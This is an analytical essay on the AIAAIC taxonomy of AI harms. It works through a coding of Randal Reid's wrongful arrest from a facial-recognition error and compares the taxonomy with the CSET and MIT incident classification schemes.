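Labour is probably a large part of the problem. Golpayegani and colleagues report that the repository has more than 2,200 incidents. Coding all of them as thoroughly as the 39 test cases would take about 56,000 annotations. Having one careful reader code each incident would take far fewer, but then nobody could measure agreement between readers. The OECD's monitor avoids this work by generating harm labels automatically. Vei and colleagues objected in September 2025 that automatic labels often identify the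 affected groups inconsistently, especially in complicated cases. Newer language models may do better, and researchers could test them on the 39 incidents that the volunteers coded by hand.

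## What does the harms taxonomy contain, and how is a case coded with it?

Anyone coding an entry has to start from the taxonomy's definition of harm. Abercrombie and colleagues define harm as any physical, psychological or other damage to "third-parties" that comes from using AI, an algorithm or automation. The definition is broad, since almost any bad outcome is some form of damage, but it excludes both faults that hurt nobody and the causes of a system's failure.

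The AI Incident Database's two records of Randal Reid's wrongful arrest show why it helps to keep causes out of a harms taxonomy. Both carry labels from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose categories include faults as well as harms. One record is labelled "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", which describes a wrong done to Reid. The other, on the database's test site, has the machine-assigned label "Lack of capability or robustness", which describes a weakness in the software. Both labels could be right, but a search for either would find only one of the records. AIAAIC's taxonomy has nothing like the second label. Abercrombie and colleagues say they could add causes and risks later, but that this would take more interpretation.

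The nine types vary in size, from two specific harms to 15.

| Harm type | Short definition | Specific harms | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Loss of control over one's decisions, identity or work | 4 | Impersonation or identity theft; copyright loss |
| Physical | Injury to people or damage to physical property | 4 | Bodily injury; property damage |
| Psychological | Damage to emotional and mental health | 11 | Addiction; radicalisation |
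| Reputational | Damage to the reputation of a person, group or organisation | 2 | Defamation; loss of confidence or trust |
| Financial and business | Damage to people's finances, or to an organisation's strategy, operations, legal position or finances | 7 | Livelihood loss; monopolisation |
| Human rights and civil liberties | Damage to fundamental rights and freedoms | 11 | Discrimination; privacy loss |
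| Societal and cultural | Damage to the functioning of societies, communities and economies | 15 | Job losses; stereotyping |
| Political and economic | Manipulation of political beliefs, and damage to political institutions and government services | 7 | Electoral interference; power concentration |
| Environmental | Direct or indirect damage to the environment | 8 | Pollution; excessive water consumption |

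The type names are only a rough guide to the harms listed under them. The economy comes up under societal and cultural harm, not in the definition of political and economic harm. That definition does include government services, but the specific harm for failing public services is also under societal and cultural harm. A coder who picks a type first and looks only within it will miss harms, so searching the full list is safer.

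A few items on the list aren't damage. "Sexualisation" means sexual interest in a technology, "increased competition" means using technology unethically to gain market share, and "political manipulation" means targeting people with tailored political messages, whether or not anyone changes their mind. Pownall and Kanayama criticise a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell for listing security breaches as a harm, because a breach can cause harm without being harmful in itself. Their objection also applies to these three items.

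### Coding the Reid case

An annotator can assign an incident as many harms as the sources support, including several of the same type, and marks each one as actual or potential. A harm is actual if the public sources explicitly state that it happened, and potential if they only suggest that it is reasonably likely. In the test data that Vei and colleagues used, annotators also chose the group that suffered the harm, from options such as workers, users and vulnerable groups, and could add a note.

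The first step is to list what happened to the people involved. Besides the six days in jail and the undisclosed face match, The New York Times' *‘Thousands of Dollars for Something I Didn’t Do’* (2023) reported that Reid missed a week of work and that the authorities towed and impounded his Jeep. It also reported that his parents hired lawyers and spent thousands of dollars, and that it took days to find out exactly what he was accused of.

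The second step is to match each of these to a specific harm, and the third is to mark it. The coding below is an illustration and not AIAAIC's own.

| What the sources report | Specific harm | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Six days in jail | Loss of right to liberty and security | Actual |
| Days without knowing the accusation, and an undisclosed face match | Loss of right to due process | Actual |
| Thousands of dollars spent on lawyers | Financial or earnings loss | Actual |
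| Police in two parishes took Reid for a thief | Defamation, libel or slander | Actual, on the taxonomy's wide definition |
| Confusion and a panicking family | Trauma | Potential at most |
| A Black man misidentified, like others before him | Discrimination | Open to dispute |

The first row is easy to code. *Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrest and Jailing* (2023), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, also treats the detention as a violation of human rights. Abercrombie and colleagues open their paper by giving wrongful arrests from facial recognition as an example of lost liberties, and the news story they cite appears to be about Reid.

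The defamation row follows the taxonomy's definition, as a coder must, though the label may surprise a lawyer. The definition covers any use of a system to create, facilitate or amplify a false perception of someone. The false match created such a perception, which spread when the Baton Rouge police trusted the information from Jefferson Parish and a second warrant followed.

Some of what happened to Reid fits no category in the taxonomy. "Property damage" requires damage or destruction, and the authorities only held his Jeep. Towing fees, or pay lost during the week of work he missed, would count as a financial loss, but The New York Times doesn't report either.

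The taxonomy defines trauma as severe and lasting emotional shock. The annotator can't mark it as actual here because the article doesn't explicitly mention it, though most readers would assume that six days in jail for somebody else's crime had a lasting emotional effect. Requiring an explicit statement keeps speculation out of the data, but it probably also means that the data understate psychological harm, since reporters can check a jail term or a legal bill more easily than a state of mind.

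Two careful annotators could disagree about whether to code Reid's case as discrimination, which the taxonomy defines as unfair treatment or an arbitrary distinction based on race or another protected characteristic. One might cite a New York Times report that Clare Garvie, an expert on police use of facial recognition, knew of four other public cases of wrongful arrest with little investigation beyond a face match, all involving Black men. The OECD's summary also mentions the potential for racial bias. The other annotator might answer that this is evidence of a pattern, and that no source shows that Reid's race caused the false match or the detective's failure to check it. The AIID's records don't resolve the disagreement. The record with the discrimination label lists only Reid as harmed, while the one with the capability label adds minorities and Black people.

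Under the rules, the second annotator has the stronger case on whether the discrimination was actual. "Potential" is defensible but fits badly, because the case is over and the question is whether discrimination already happened. AIAAIC's taxonomy uses "potential" both for harm that may still come and for past harm that nobody can confirm. The AIID's taxonomy of goals, methods and failures handles this uncertainty better. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" to show how firmly they can assign it.

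Choosing the affected group is also difficult. The police used the software on Reid, so "subjects", one of the groups in the test data, seems the natural choice. But Vei and colleagues found almost no harms recorded for subjects, and most for users and vulnerable groups. An annotator who put Reid under "vulnerable groups" would probably be doing so because he is Black, which raises the argument about discrimination again.

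### Is a business harmed by its own system a third party?

The $200,000 that the sheriff's office paid Reid was a financial loss from the use of an AI system, but the office was not a third party in the ordinary sense, because it had used the system itself.

Abercrombie and colleagues don't define "third-parties", and other parts of the taxonomy suggest a looser meaning. Financial and business harm includes strategic, operational, legal and financial harm to a business. The businesses meant could be only other companies, such as a firm whose designs a rival's image generator has copied. But one specific harm covers damage to a business system through malfunction, which sounds like damage to a company's own equipment. "Business" is also one of the affected groups in the test data, and Vei and colleagues say these groups can include people who develop and deploy technology.

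Neither reading works in every case. If deployers count, the compensation paid to Reid becomes a further harm, as it would have in the old columns for internal harm. If they never count, the taxonomy can't record a hospital's loss when scheduling software it bought wipes its records, though the hospital is plainly a victim. A workable rule would count damage the system does to its deployer but exclude the deployer's costs of putting things right for others. This would fit most of the definitions, but AIAAIC would have to write it down.

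### Overlapping harms

The taxonomy lets specific harms overlap. Abercrombie and colleagues say that similar harms under different types are distinct concepts, though several pairs look like duplicates. For example, "personal health deterioration" is a physical harm to an individual, while "damage to public health" is a societal harm to groups or communities. Both are likely to apply if enough individuals fall ill.

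Two of the taxonomy's election-related harms can occur separately. "Loss of right to free elections", a human rights harm, means that people can't take part in elections, or can't do so freely. "Electoral interference", a political harm, means false or misleading information that can interrupt or mislead voters. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a robocall that used a fake Joe Biden voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote. This is electoral interference but not loss of the right to free elections, because everyone who answered the call could still vote. If faulty software had removed eligible people from the electoral roll without anyone spreading a falsehood, only "loss of right to free elections" would apply.

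The reply is less convincing for work. Suppose a publisher replaces an illustrator with an image generator. "Job losses", a societal harm, covers the replacement of human jobs by technology. "Livelihood loss", a financial harm, covers the loss of people's ability to support themselves. Its definition includes groups as well as individuals, so the two harms don't divide between society and individuals as the health harms do. A coder can still separate them by checking what happened to the illustrator next. An illustrator who finds similar work within a week has lost a job but not a livelihood. Otherwise, "livelihood loss" and "financial or earnings loss" apply too.

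Overlaps within a single type are harder to defend, because the reply doesn't cover them. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes a Dutch system that wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. A family's loss of benefits would fit both "benefits/entitlements loss" and "loss of social rights and access to public services". Both are human rights harms, and both mention housing and some form of social security.

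*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, which has a rival list of 66 harms, gives a useful test for such cases: a category is justified if some harm would fit nowhere else. "Loss of right to free elections" passes because no other category quite covers a voter missing from the electoral roll. "Excessive landfill" probably fails because it concerns discarded electronic equipment, nearly all of which "electronic waste" and "pollution" could cover.

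Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether any incident taxonomy can be both complete and free of overlap without becoming too coarse to be informative. Allowing overlap is therefore a reasonable choice, but it affects how people should count harms. The Dutch family would add two human rights harms to a simple tally, and a type with 15 specific harms has more chances to be counted than a type with two. Counting the incidents that have at least one harm of a given type avoids the double counting, but types with more specific harms still have more chances to be counted.

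### How CSET and MIT classify harm

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, has a stricter test for AI harm, set out by Hoffmann and Frase. It requires an entity that experienced harm or potential harm, a harm event or "issue", an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. AI need not be the only cause, but it must be a necessary one. Hoffmann and Frase exclude the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train in Delhi, because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check. They include the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber, because the car's model struggled to recognise jaywalkers.

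AIAAIC's definition requires only that the harm result from the use of a system, and it includes automation, so an annotator could probably record the Delhi crash as property damage. Smog from a data centre's turbines would also pass AIAAIC's test, but it would fail CSET's because it doesn't come from anything the AI did. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* give some idea of how many incidents CSET's stricter test excludes. Annotators found differential treatment by race in 43 incidents, and 37 of those met the full definition of AI harm.

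Reid's case passes all four parts. In CSET's next step, Hoffmann and Frase divide harm into tangible harm, which others can observe and verify, and intangible harm, which they generally can't. They count financial loss as tangible and violations of civil rights as intangible. The lawyers' bills would therefore be a tangible harm and the six days in jail an intangible one, which is strange because anyone could confirm the jail term from the records.

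The split exists because annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, an AI camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, and others would say the fans or the referee suffered distress. In its taxonomy for the AIID, CSET stopped separating actual from potential harm in the intangible categories because the line was unclear and the reports often lacked the detail to draw it. AIAAIC's annotators have to draw that line for all 69 harms, most of which CSET would call intangible.

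CSET makes finer distinctions than AIAAIC for tangible harm. If a self-driving car runs a red light and a pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, CSET records a near miss. If the junction is empty, it records a less imminent potential for harm. AIAAIC would mark both as potential harm. CSET applied its taxonomy to nearly 300 AIID incidents before it stopped annotating in June 2024.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* also covers AIID incidents and has 13 categories of harm. Ten come from CSET's taxonomy, and MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation and abuse. AIAAIC's list has no specific harm for the last of these. A coder would have to combine others, such as "harassment/abuse/intimidation", "dehumanisation/objectification" and "trauma", so a researcher could not find the cases with a single search.

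Abercrombie and colleagues' comparison of taxonomies doesn't show that gap, since its rows are AIAAIC's nine types. The comparison is also harsh on CSET, which gets no tick for autonomy, psychological or reputational harm. Hoffmann and Frase give psychological harm, damage to a company's reputation and theft of intellectual property as examples of intangible harm, and AIAAIC puts the last of these under autonomy. They aren't standard categories in CSET's framework, which may explain the missing ticks, but users can add them.

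### No scale for severity

Unlike AIAAIC's 2024 taxonomy, MIT's tracker rates how severe each harm was. A language model reads the AIID's reports and gives each incident one of five levels in every harm category, from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". A "Negligible" rating can mean either a small harm or no reported harm of that type. MIT says the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the article with the evidence has not yet been published.

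The ratings apply to single incidents, and MIT acknowledges that they miss harms that build up across many events, such as worker displacement. AIAAIC's list does include such harms, among them "job losses" and "societal inequality", but someone still has to find an entry to record them under.

People also find severity difficult to judge. Hoffmann and Frase left it for future work. Vei and colleagues note that annotators may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss but disagree about how much worse. They also cite evidence that the AIID's curators often rate the same incident differently. They instead rank the affected groups, but this cannot distinguish a small harm from a large one to the same group.

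The taxonomy has no severity scale, so six days in jail and six years in jail get the same code. Abercrombie and colleagues warn that a taxonomy can oversimplify, which leads people to misjudge how serious a harm was and to respond inadequately. They also warn of "normalisation", where grouping an event with many others can make it seem less important, even if it was devastating for the few people it affected. An annotator can describe Reid's time in jail in the notes, but a search for "loss of right to liberty and security" will still return his case along with that of someone the police held for an hour.
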